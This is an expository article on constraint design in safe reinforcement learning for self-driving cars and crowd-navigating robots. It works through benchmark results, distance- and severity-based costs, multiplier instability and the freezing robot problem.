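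Another option is to limit the average number of collisions in the worst few per cent of hours. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk, which *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) defines as the expected value over the tail of the distribution. All the mixture's collisions fall within its worst 5% of hours, so the average there is 0.03 ÷ 0.05 = 0.6. To bring that down to 0.03, the car would have to limit reckless driving to 0.5% of hours, and it would earn 20.05.

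For a plain count of rare collisions, a limit on the worst 5% is equivalent to a limit on the average that is twenty times stricter. It becomes more useful when the cost measures severity. A car that does 100 units of damage every 10 hours and a car that does 100,000 units every 10,000 hours both average 10 units an hour. In the worst 1% of hours, however, the first car averages 100 units and the second averages 1,000.

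A designer can also require the expected cost of the car's next action to stay within the limit in every state, as Ray and colleagues do in one version. If each trip counts as one action and the limit is 0.01 collisions a trip, a reckless trip that averages 0.1 is far over the limit. But the formula averages over the policy's random choices, so a car that chose at random before each trip, with a one in ten chance of driving recklessly, would meet the limit in every state. To rule this out, the limit has to apply to each action the car might take.

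| Limit | Value for the mixture | Does the mixture pass? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.03 collisions an hour on average | 0.03 | Yes |
| At most a 3% chance of any collision in an hour | 2.7% | Yes |
| At most 0.03 collisions an hour on average in the worst 5% of hours | 0.6 | No |
| At most 0.01 expected collisions on any trip the car may choose | 0.1 on a reckless trip | No |

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter form, in which the total cost must stay within the limit with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022) describes this as much stronger than limits on the average or the tail. At a limit of zero, all three are equivalent, because the number of collisions can't be negative, so its average is zero only if the probability of a collision is zero. The taxi would then drive carefully all the time and give up 1 of its 21 an hour.

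Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, combine two of these ideas. They consider the probability of an unsafe state under an average limit too high for driving, so they also require the car's next several states to be free of danger. They judge danger by speed, heading and the time left before a collision. But they enforce the extra requirement with a second multiplier, so during training it still acts as a penalty, and the car can violate it while the penalty is low.

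### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to measure how well algorithms keep to an average limit. A robot crosses a cluttered arena to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. There are three robots: a simple one called Point, a two-wheel-drive one called Car and a four-legged one called Doggo. Combining the three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter gives 18 environments with constraints. The layout changes every episode so that a robot can't succeed by memorising it.

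The cost is 1 at every step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, so the robot is allowed to be unsafe in 2.5% of steps. Since the cost counts steps, sitting in a hazard zone for 25 steps uses as much of the budget as 25 separate bumps.

The researchers started with two standard training algorithms that ignored the cost, PPO and TRPO, and then added a multiplier to each. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a penalty from scratch at every update by solving an approximate version of the constrained problem. The results below are averages over all 18 environments, expressed as a fraction of PPO's.

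| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above budget | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The multiplier methods came close to meeting the budget, but CPO did not. This was surprising because the 2017 paper that introduced CPO had reported the opposite. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. CPO earned more reward, but they rank any agent over budget below every agent within it.

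Staying within budget greatly reduced reward. The multiplier methods kept between a quarter and a third of PPO's reward overall, but only 0% and 5% with Doggo, and a robot can easily be safe if it achieves nothing. The researchers tuned the settings by hand and ran each experiment only three times, so small differences in the table are unreliable, but the gap between 0.018 and 0.593 is large.

### Benchmarks since Safety Gym

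Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) produced a successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*, that many later studies use. Tomilin and colleagues later built a much faster simulator, which let them do ten runs of 500 million steps for each experiment. They tested seven safety methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a budget of 25.

PPO with a multiplier stayed within budget in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, compared with 50% for PPO that subtracted the cost from the reward at a fixed weight. This is good evidence for OpenAI's view that training should adjust the penalty, though a better fixed weight might have narrowed the gap.

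The multiplier method was again conservative, with the highest reward among methods that stayed within budget in only two of the 24 combinations. P3O and FOCOPS did so in eight and six, but they stayed within budget less often, at 71% and 83% of the time. The method based on *Saute RL*, which has the strictest aim of the seven, stayed within budget 25% of the time.

Better tuning may recover some of the lost reward. PPO limits how far the policy can change in one update, and tightening that limit raised the multiplier method's reward on a box-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81. A safer robot can also earn almost as much reward as a less careful one. In one episode of the goal task, a robot trained with another constrained method went around most of the hazards and still reached 31 goals, compared with 33 for a robot that cut straight through them.

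### Aiming for no violations at all

Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. Wagner and colleagues instead measure the share of episodes with no violations. They set the budget to zero and test 11 methods, including their own, on Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

On some easier tasks, several methods had no violations in at least 97% of episodes. On the four harder tasks, which involved reaching goals or pushing boxes among many hazards, no method exceeded 93%. On each of these four, the method with the highest violation-free share earned negative reward, so it avoided violations without doing the task. Wagner and colleagues' own method earned positive reward on all four, with violation-free shares between 66% and 79%. At each update, it requires only 75% of the largest available cost reduction, which leaves room to improve the reward.

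Their results include a real example of the same problem as the taxi's reckless hours. On one goal task, their method had an average cost of 18, below the usual budget of 25. But 68% of episodes had no cost, so the other 32% must have averaged about 56, more than twice the budget.

When Wagner and colleagues raised the cost budget to 15 for the other methods, these became considerably less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, the gain in reward was modest. A zero budget is also difficult for methods that use multipliers, because the multipliers can then only rise.

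Oh and colleagues eliminated violations during training, in five runs on each of two tasks, by checking every action before the robot carried it out. Their safety filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre. If the robot can still stop without a violation, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The robots ended up with at least as much reward as those trained without the filter. A second filter, which used a learned estimate of safety instead of a simulation, allowed some violations.

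They also prove that a robot with a perfect filter, one that overrides an action only when it would take the robot out of the largest safe region, can perform as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails. The practical version needs an accurate simulation and a robot that is safe once it has stopped. Both conditions hold in an arena with fixed walls and pillars. On a motorway, other drivers are hard to simulate and a car stopped in the fast lane is in danger.

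### Forbidding actions during training or only afterwards

Oh and colleagues kept their filter on throughout training. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) show in *Deep Constrained Q-learning* why a car can drive worse if designers train it without restrictions and block the forbidden actions only at the end.

Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a), the total reward the car can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. If forbidden actions are allowed in training and blocked only when the car drives, these values include rewards that the car can collect only by breaking the rules. Suppose one road leads to a fork between a forbidden route worth 3 and a permitted route worth 1, and another road is worth 2 and breaks no rules. Unrestricted training values the road to the fork at 3, so the car takes it, but at the fork it can take only the route worth 1.

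Kalweit and colleagues apply the rules inside the learning update:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount on future reward and s′ is the next state. The maximum covers only the permitted actions a′, so the value of the road to the fork drops to 1 and the car takes the road worth 2.

Kalweit and colleagues tested this on a simulated motorway with 20 to 80 vehicles. The car could keep its lane or move left or right, and it earned reward for staying close to a desired speed. It had to change lanes safely, obey a keep-right rule like Germany's and make no more than two lane changes in ten seconds. The car with rules added only after training did not change lanes in any of ten training runs. The car trained with the rules drove fast and was the only one to obey all of them at every step. They also tried 50 settings for each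 of two kinds of fixed penalty, and the resulting cars were either fast with many violations or slow with few.

None of this measures collisions. The comparison with the penalised cars concerns only the keep-right and comfort rules, because those cars had the same block on unsafe lane changes. The safety rule required a time gap to the vehicle ahead, based on a planner's prediction of how the traffic would move.

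## Using a minimum distance to stand for harm

The safety rule in Kalweit and colleagues' motorway test concerned the gap to the vehicle ahead rather than crashes. Many designers also use distance in place of crashes, because near approaches, unlike crashes, are common enough to learn from. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, bases a cost on closeness so that short simulated runs contain enough events to show whether a change has made the car safer. A penalty for collisions alone also gives a near miss the same score as a drive with plenty of room, as Abouelazm and colleagues describe.

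But a smaller minimum distance does not always mean more harm. In Tomashevskiy's own results, a filter that checked each action before the car carried it out cut the average collision rate over four simulated driving tasks from 0.082 to 0.007. Yet in the tests that also recorded distances, the smallest gap shrank in all four tasks, by between 17% and 36%. A designer who judged these cars by their minimum distance would have concluded that the filter made them more dangerous.

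### Counting the steps inside the margin

The simplest distance cost counts the time steps that a vehicle spends too close to an obstacle. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (2024) sets the cost at 1 for each time step within 0.3 metres of an obstacle and at 0 otherwise. Safety Gym's cost works the same way, but uses hazard zones instead of distances.

Take the delivery van in the narrow street again, with a margin of 1 metre and a budget of 10 per trip. Suppose the car meets the van on every trip and does the same thing each time, which avoids the problems with average limits. A time step lasts half a second. The car passes at 1 metre per second, leaving a gap of 0.6 metres. It has to travel about 10 metres, the length of the van plus its own, so it spends 20 steps inside the margin. The cost is 20, twice the budget.

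Now suppose the car comes down the street at 10 metres per second and drifts into the side of the van. It is 0.5 metres away at one step and touching at the next, and the crash ends the episode. The car spends two steps inside the margin, for a cost of 2, so the constraint allows the crash even though it rules out the careful pass.

The car can also lower the count by driving faster. At 2 metres per second the same pass takes 10 steps and just meets the budget, and at 10 metres per second it takes two steps, which is no more than the count for the crash.

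A trained car wouldn't necessarily choose to crash. If the reward comes on arrival, the car loses it by crashing and does better by racing past the van. The constraint is at fault because it is supposed to limit harm whatever the reward, but here it rules out the one way of passing that most passengers would want.

Part of the trouble is that a crash ends the episode, so no more cost is added. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* warns that costs can look deceptively low when episodes end early. In its test with a simulated hopping robot, one method had lower costs than another early in training, but its episodes were also much shorter. A designer could add a large fixed cost for contact. Adding 20 would raise the crash's total to 22, well over budget, while the careful pass would still total 20.

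### Grading the cost by distance and speed

The alternative is to weight some steps inside the margin more heavily than others. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) uses the shortfall, the amount by which the gap falls below 1 metre, as a penalty in its reward. In the narrow street, the shortfall is 0.4 metres throughout the pass, and 0.5 and then 1.0 metres in the crash. *Evaluation of Safety Constraints in Autonomous Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the vehicle's speed at each step inside the margin. Neither measure is enough here on its own, but their product is.

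| Cost of each step inside the margin | Careful pass | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Shortfall | 8 | 1.5 |
| Speed | 20 | 20 |
| Shortfall × speed | 8 | 15 |

With a budget of 10, only the product permits the pass and forbids the crash.

Angulo and colleagues tested the speed version on a simulated vehicle moving among fixed obstacles, with a margin of 0.5 metres. Adding the constraint to the algorithm increased the average closest approach on successful runs from 0.61 to 0.67 metres. There is little sign that it prevented crashes, since collisions fell only from 3.75% to 3.5% of runs, which could easily be chance. Arrivals fell from 96.25% to 94.5%, because the constrained vehicle sometimes stopped abruptly and neither arrived nor crashed.

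There is better evidence for basing the penalty on how severe a crash is. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (Porav and Newman, 2019) compares two policies trained to steer and brake when a collision is about to happen. One was penalized a fixed amount for any collision, and the other an amount based on established models of injury severity. Both did better than braking in a straight line, and the policy trained on injury severity did best.

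Grading can also change which car looks safer. In one set of tests in *DriveVLM-RL*, an older agent had the fewest collisions, 0.13 per episode, with an average impact speed of 4.6 km/h. The new agent had 0.20 collisions per episode, but at 0.7 km/h, because it had nearly stopped by the time it touched anything. A count favours the older agent and impact speed favours the new one. (Both speeds are at or below walking pace, so I wouldn't read much into this about real injuries.)

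*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) replaces distance with a learned estimate of which states are safe. The cost is zero in those states and rises steadily as the car moves outside them, up to a maximum of 1. Severe violations can therefore get a higher cost than slight ones, which a yes-or-no cost would not allow, but all violations beyond the cap get the same cost.

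Multiplying shortfall by speed makes the total cost of a pass the same however fast the car goes, because speed multiplied by time is distance. Twenty steps at 1 metre per second cost 8, and so do two steps at 10 metres per second. Slowing down for the van therefore doesn't reduce the cost. The cost also rises with the length of the vehicle being passed. If the van is towing a trailer and the careful pass takes 30 steps, the cost is 12 and the pass is over budget again.

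### The worst moment instead of the total

Both problems disappear if the limit applies to the highest cost at any one step. The careful pass then costs 0.4, whether it takes 20 steps or 30. Passing at 10 metres per second costs 4, and the crash costs 10. A limit of 1 would permit the careful pass and forbid the other two.

This limit still has some odd results, because it lets the car touch the van at just under 1 metre per second, or pass it at motorway speed with a gap of slightly more than a metre. But a long, careful manoeuvre no longer looks worse than a short, violent one, and the car cannot make up for a dangerous moment by driving well for the rest of the trip. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) also notes this last advantage for limits on each step.

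Standard training methods work with totals, so a limit on the maximum has to be rewritten as a limit on a total. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this by recording the highest cost so far as part of the agent's state and counting only increases over it. In the crash, the cost is 5 at one step and 10 at the next, so the program counts 5 and then another 5, which add up to the maximum of 10. In the careful pass, it counts 0.4 at the first step and nothing after that. This method avoids using a separate constraint for every step, which would require computation that grows nearly with the cube of the episode's length.

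Zhao and colleagues limit the average of this maximum over many episodes, so careful trips can still offset a crash. A car that passes the van carefully on 19 trips and crashes on the twentieth has an average maximum of 0.88, which meets a limit of 1.

The multiplier method also becomes less dependable. When the limit is on total cost, adjusting the fine can, under mild conditions, lead training to the best policy that meets the limit. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can fail when the limit applies to the maximum, even in a problem with only two states. They propose instead to reduce whichever is larger, a scaled-down measure of lost reward or the amount by which the maximum exceeds its limit. The best solution under this method gives up no reward and exceeds the limit by at most a tolerance the designer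 chooses. They also train against the worst of a range of possible environments, because a car that stays within the limit in a simulator may exceed it on a real road.

Tomashevskiy's filter sets a limit for each step by dividing what remains of the trip's budget by the number of steps left, and it makes the limit stricter in dense or changing traffic. It blocks any action that would use more than the limit. On a 200-step trip with a budget of 10, the limit starts at 0.05 or less, so the filter would block the careful pass, which uses 0.4 per step. If the car had used none of its budget and traffic was light, the filter would allow the pass once only 25 steps remained, even though the van is no safer to pass at the end of the route than at the beginning.

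### Long violations and brief ones

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* proposes a metric that separates prolonged violations from occasional ones. Each episode's score is its longest unbroken run of unsafe steps divided by the length of the episode. The metric takes the highest score in each batch of episodes and averages these scores over a stretch of training. The published figures average only the worst tenth of the batches.

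Two methods can violate a constraint equally often and still score differently on the new metric. In one task, an agent tries to get close to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden area. CPO and WCSAC both spent 11% of their training steps in violation, but in the last third of training CPO scored 0.20 on the metric and WCSAC scored 0.50. In WCSAC's worst batches, a single violation could last about half an episode.

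The case for the metric is that a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones, and that an agent learns more about a boundary by staying near it than by going far past it. This is reasonable for a cleaning robot that strays into the wrong room, but for the van, the metric again wrongly ranks the careful pass as worse than a crash. On a 200-step trip, the careful pass scores 20 ÷ 200 = 0.10, while a crash at step 100 scores 2 ÷ 100 = 0.02.

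A low score can also come from an agent that has settled on an unsafe route. In the same task, TRPO with a multiplier had the lowest score in the last third of training, 0.19, because it had learned to take a short path through the forbidden area. Its average cost was 9, above the limit of 5. The metric should therefore be read alongside the total cost, as its designers recommend.

### Limits on collisions and distance together

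A designer might keep the distance margin and add a separate limit on collisions. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Constraint Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Safety-Critical Applications*, point out that a car sometimes can't make progress while also avoiding collisions and keeping its buffer from fixed objects. The narrow street is such a case.

Like Oh and colleagues, they object to average limits, and they propose a limit that applies in every state the car can reach. This makes the choice of cost matter even more. If the car meets the van on only one trip in 20, the careful pass's counted cost of 20 averages out at 1 per trip, well within a budget of 10. If the same budget applies from the moment the car reaches the van, the expected cost of the pass is 20, so the limit forbids it but still permits the crash, which has a cost of 2.

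Their training method, Objective Suppression, reduces the influence of the reward as danger rises. The program learns to estimate Q, the violations it expects from each action, for each constraint. It then multiplies the reward's influence on the policy by:

e^(−κ × total Q)

The setting κ controls how sharply the influence falls. If κ is 1, the reward has full influence when the total is 0, 37% of it when the total is 1, and 5% when the total is 3. Each constraint's influence grows with its Q, so training focuses on the more pressing danger. Zhou and colleagues combine this with Recovery RL, an earlier method in which a separate policy takes over when the estimated danger is too high.

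They tested the combination in CARLA, with limits on collisions and on leaving the lane:

| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Out-of-lane violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalties | 159.4 | 0.55 | 63.0 |
| Recovery RL | 124.8 | 0.24 | 33.4 |
| Recovery RL with Objective Suppression | 83.2 | 0.078 | 13.0 |

The car earned a third less reward than with Recovery RL alone and about half of what it earned with weighted penalties, though Zhou and colleagues call the loss small. They trained each method only three times, and Recovery RL's results varied a lot, so the improvement over weighted penalties is clearer than the improvement over Recovery RL. The test had no distance buffer, so a designer can't learn from it whether the method would get a car past the van.

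A test with a simulated four-legged robot shows more clearly how constraints can conflict. The robot had to avoid obstacles without collapsing. When Recovery RL put a high weight on staying upright, its recovery policy ignored the obstacles. With a low weight, the robot tended to collapse in front of them. Adding Objective Suppression reduced collisions from 6.5 to 4.4, with 5% less reward and about the same rate of collapse.

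Zhou and colleagues also tried a variant on proprietary data from thousands of miles of real driving. Compared with Recovery RL alone, it reduced harsh braking by 38% but the collision rate by only 2%. They then put it on a fleet of real vehicles and report that it performed as it had in simulation, but give no separate figures for the road.

### Multiplying the chance of a collision by its severity

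A distance margin doesn't account for where everyone is heading. Abouelazm and colleagues consider time to collision a better measure for moving traffic. It is the time until impact if everyone keeps the same speed and course. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists penalties based on it among those already in use. The car creeping past the van isn't on course to hit it, so it has no time to collision. The drifting car is half a second from impact at its first step inside the margin.

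*BAP-SRL* (2026) uses time to collision to estimate the probability of a crash and multiplies this by the potential harm. The result gives the car a warning signal during training before it hits anything. The method also adds a fixed penalty on impact.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use a more detailed version. Their reward uses the same amounts for arriving and for hitting a pedestrian as *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, so by itself it could favour a dangerous trip. A separate cost function is meant to prevent this. The car plans up to two seconds ahead, and the program predicts where nearby road users will be at each moment of the plan. It then calculates:

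risk = probability of collision × harm

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and rises with impact speed, adjusted for the masses of the two parties. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian, the formula assigns 95% of the speed difference to the pedestrian. A side impact has a harm of about 0.02 at an adjusted speed of 1 metre per second, 0.08 at 10 and 0.34 at 20.

For each road user, the program keeps the highest risk at any moment of the plan. The cost gives equal weight to the average risk across everyone involved, the differences between their risks, and the greatest harm anyone could suffer. This last term leaves out probability, so a very unlikely but catastrophic crash still counts. The costs of successive plans add up over the trip.

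Li and Okhrin trained their cars on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company, and tested them on 75 others. Without the cost function, the average risk to other road users was 0.398. With cost limits of 1, 0.75 and 0.6, it fell to 0.099, 0.088 and 0.071. Subtracting the same cost from the reward instead of limiting it gave an average risk of 0.158.

Li and Okhrin also trained a "selfish" car whose cost included only the risk to itself. They argue that protecting others makes the car safer too, and at the two stricter limits the ethical car faced less risk than the selfish one. But at a limit of 1, the selfish car faced less risk, at 0.025 compared with 0.031.

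These figures measure the same risk that the cars learned to reduce, so they are weaker evidence than a fall in crashes or injuries would be. Individual scenes add a little more evidence. In one, another driver turned onto the main road in front of the test car, which had right of way. The car trained without the cost function hit the other vehicle, while the ethical car gave way.

The probability estimate can also be too low. The program sets it to zero unless the car's planned position overlaps with the other party's predicted position, and accounts for uncertainty in the prediction only when they overlap. A careful pass of the van therefore adds nothing to the estimated collision risk, however long it takes. Passing a cyclist with a few centimetres to spare also adds nothing if the predicted path stays just clear, even though the cyclist could wobble into the car.

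A cost that follows harm this closely also loses much of the practical advantage of distance. Li and Okhrin found that the cost was close to zero for most of training, with occasional spikes, so the car had few useful examples to learn from. To compensate, they replayed experiences more often when the program had predicted their reward or cost badly. Among the cars they trained with a cost limit of 1, only the one that combined this replay with a memory of recent steps learned to stay within the limit.

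## When the constraints leave the car no useful action

A constraint can measure harm accurately and still leave the car with nothing useful to do. Sometimes no policy satisfies the constraint, as when a child runs out a few metres in front of a moving car. Sometimes the only policy that satisfies it is standing still, as with the one-metre rule in the street with the delivery van. Sometimes a sensible driving policy would satisfy it, but training or planning never finds that policy, so the car stays put.

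A car that is forbidden to move looks the same to a bystander as one that has failed to find a permitted route, but the two problems need different fixes. If only a parked car can meet the constraint, the designer has to rewrite the constraint. If a car that drives well could meet it, loosening the constraint makes the car less safe without helping it find a route.

### States from which the car can still avoid a crash

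Whether a car can meet a constraint depends on where it starts. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) uses the term "viability kernel" for the set of starting states from which the constraints can be satisfied at all times.

A car heading towards a wall across the road at speed v, with braking rate b, needs v² ÷ 2b metres to stop, so the kernel contains every state in which the wall is at least that far away. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres. If the wall is only 40 metres away, the car is outside the kernel. It will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second if it brakes immediately and at 20 if it doesn't brake. A cost of 1 per collision is the same for both crashes, so it doesn't favour braking.

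The definition requires only that some sequence of actions keeps the car safe for each possible course of chance events, and the sequence can differ from one course to another. Suppose a cyclist ahead may wobble left or right, and the car is too close to stop but could pass on the other side. A safe swerve exists whichever way the cyclist goes, so this state is in the kernel. But if the car has to choose a side before the cyclist moves, it can't be sure of choosing correctly. Vaskov and colleagues also define a narrower kernel for a single policy. It contains only the states from which that policy stays safe whatever happens, so the state in the cyclist example wouldn't be in any policy's kernel.

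Designers commonly start training episodes from states they believe are inside the kernel. Vaskov and colleagues object that the car may then rarely reach the kernel's boundaries, and may behave unsafely when it does. Other drivers can also force a car out of the kernel, even if it started inside.

### Why the multiplier can rise without end

If every policy exceeds the side-effect limit, the multiplier method keeps raising the penalty indefinitely, and Vaskov and colleagues warn that this destabilises learning.

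Suppose a designer trains a car on recorded traffic scenes, and in five of every 100 scenes a crash is unavoidable from the first moment. The budget is 0.03 collisions per scene and the step size is 10. The fine for a collision then rises by at least 10 × (0.05 − 0.03) = 0.2 every round, reaching at least 2,000 after 10,000 rounds. If a completed trip is worth 10 points, the car now scores higher by staying parked whenever driving adds more than a 0.5% chance of a collision. After 100,000 rounds, an added chance of 0.05% is enough to keep it parked. The car learns not to drive in the other 95 scenes because of crashes it cannot avoid in the five.

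*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a policy trained with a single Lagrange multiplier for all states tends to become too cautious where driving is safe while remaining unsafe where it is dangerous.

One remedy is to learn a separate multiplier for each state. In *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), the multiplier converges to zero where the car is comfortably safe and to a finite value on the boundary of the feasible region. Outside that region it grows towards infinity, so a very large multiplier is a sign that the car can no longer meet the constraint. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the reward stops counting there and the policy is trained only to reduce the danger. That seems right for a car about to hit a wall, which should brake regardless of its arrival time. The reward still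 influences the policy in the 95 ordinary scenes.

A computer can't store an infinite multiplier, so *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* allows the multiplier to be capped at a large value. *FAWAC* (2024) describes a simpler scheme, where the multiplier is either zero or one fixed value, depending on whether the state is feasible. Both turn the constraint back into a penalty of limited size, so the designer again has to ensure that no reward is large enough to outweigh it. Vaskov and colleagues instead change the cost so that it includes only harm beyond what a safe default policy would have caused.

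### The freezing robot problem

The best-studied case of a machine stopping when it could safely move is a robot in a crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary and sometimes dangerous detours, even though a usable path typically exists.

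*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the argument in detail. A simple planner predicts each pedestrian separately, assuming that the person will keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction, with some random variation. The uncertainty grows the further ahead it predicts. If the planner allows for a person straying half a metre to either side for each second ahead, the person might be anywhere in a band two metres wide after two seconds. After five seconds, the band is five metres wide, so a single pedestrian blocks a five-metre corridor.

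Many researchers have tried to solve this by predicting each person better, which works only in sparse crowds. Some built more detailed models of how people walk. Others held the uncertainty at a low level, reasoning that the robot keeps making new plans as it gets closer. Trautman shows that better prediction fails in dense crowds even if the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk. With those paths fixed, the robot can use only the floor space they leave free. As more people enter the same area, the best remaining path gets worse without limit, and any uncertainty about the paths blocks more of the floor.

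Four people, each half a metre wide, are walking side by side down a three-metre-wide corridor towards a robot of the same width as each of them. They leave five gaps of 20 centimetres. The robot has perfectly predicted the paths they would take if it weren't there, and it can't fit through any of the gaps. But people usually move closer together when somebody comes the other way, and these four could free up to a metre by doing so.

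A planner therefore has to predict how people will respond to the robot. Trautman considers assuming that everyone will give way to whatever path the robot chooses, and rejects this because it would produce an obnoxious and potentially dangerous robot. He instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everyone's paths together. The probability of a set of paths is proportional to:

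ψ × p(robot's path) × p(first person's path) × p(second person's path) × …

The individual probabilities favour paths that take each person, and the robot, where they were already going. The term ψ makes a set of paths less likely if it brings any two of them close together. For each pair at each moment, it includes a factor of:

1 − α × exp(−d² ÷ 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the size of the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when they are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.87 at 2h. In the corridor, the factor makes it very unlikely that everyone walks straight ahead, and much more likely that people shuffle sideways to let the robot through. The robot takes the first step of the most probable set of paths, looks again and recalculates. If somebody refuses to make room, the robot's observations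 eventually outweigh its expectation of cooperation, and it goes around.

### Tests in real and simulated crowds

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this idea in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013). Over about three months, they collected 488 runs in which a robot crossed six metres of a university cafeteria at lunchtime. They had enlarged the robot to roughly the size of a human torso and given it a sun hat because diners had barely noticed the original. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted these runs as unsafe.

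The planner that predicted people separately was unsafe in 63% of its runs, compared with 19% for the best cooperative planner, but the first planner's runs also had denser crowds. The last column below gives an estimate of how often each cooperative planner would have been unsafe in the first planner's mix of crowd densities, based on its own results at each density.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe in the same mix of crowds |
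|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, with likely destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

On this estimate, the best cooperative planner halved the unsafe runs rather than cutting them by more than two-thirds. The estimate is rough because some densities had only two or three runs. The simpler cooperative planner still did better than the non-cooperative one, despite its cruder model of where each person was heading. This supports Trautman's view that cooperation matters more than accurate individual prediction. All the planners consistently failed at the highest densities, above 0.8 people per square metre.

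When the non-cooperative robot found no safe way through the crowd, it often crept along the walls instead of freezing, and couldn't steer accurately enough to avoid hitting them. A fourth planner, which only moved straight ahead when the way was clear, was always safe, but it stopped making progress above 0.55 people per square metre.

Trautman and Patel (2020) report in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* that researchers have since reproduced the freezing problem several times. They also warn that simulations make robots look better than they are, because simulated people move out of the way too readily. One of their planners had no collisions in a simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs on recordings of a real crowd. Recordings have the opposite bias, because recorded pedestrians can't make room for anyone. Trautman and Patel also argue against tuning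 a term like ψ to a particular dataset, because doing so builds in an unjustified assumption about how much people will change their paths.

*TASC* (2026) points out that real pedestrians do not reliably cooperate in the way that ORCA, a widely used planner, assumes. Some newer methods depend less on people making room. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a robot that joined the flow of pedestrians froze less often than its competitors, even when the pedestrians were recordings that couldn't react. In *Following Is All You Need* (2025), a robot picked people to walk behind and got through a crowded 150-metre campus corridor without deadlock. So a robot can avoid freezing without a model of cooperation, provided someone is heading in the same direction.

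Reinforcement learning can also reduce freezing, but the robot may still hit people. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a simulated robot to cross a three-metre square containing 11 to 16 pedestrians. Its reward included a penalty for entering people's personal space. Summing this penalty over everyone nearby would make it grow with the crowd until it discouraged all movement, so they scaled it down as more people came close. In crowds of up to 21, the robot reached its goal in more than 99% of runs and froze much less than geometric planners such as ORCA. However, it reached the goal without a collision in only 86% of runs, so in at least 13% it hit someone on the way.

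Stopping also causes problems for other people. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes a cleaning robot that halted in a stream of passengers at an airport gate. The passengers couldn't tell whether it was waiting for them. When they started to walk around it, it set off again into the path of a mother and child, who had to hurry to get past.

### Assuming that other drivers are reasonable

A car on a motorway has the same difficulty as the robot in the corridor. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car surrounded by other vehicles, where no action it takes can guarantee that it won't be hit. A rule against ever being in that position would prevent the car from leaving the parking lot.

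Their alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. RSS is an interpretation of the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The car must never cause an accident, and it must allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, but not for everything they could physically do. The three researchers had earlier proposed keeping safety rules outside the learned part of a driving policy, and RSS is an example of what those rules could be.

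The best-known rule sets the gap to the vehicle ahead. The car behind assumes that the leader may suddenly brake hard, and that it will itself take a moment to respond and then brake more gently. The minimum safe distance is:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a)² ÷ 2b_own − v_f² ÷ 2b_lead

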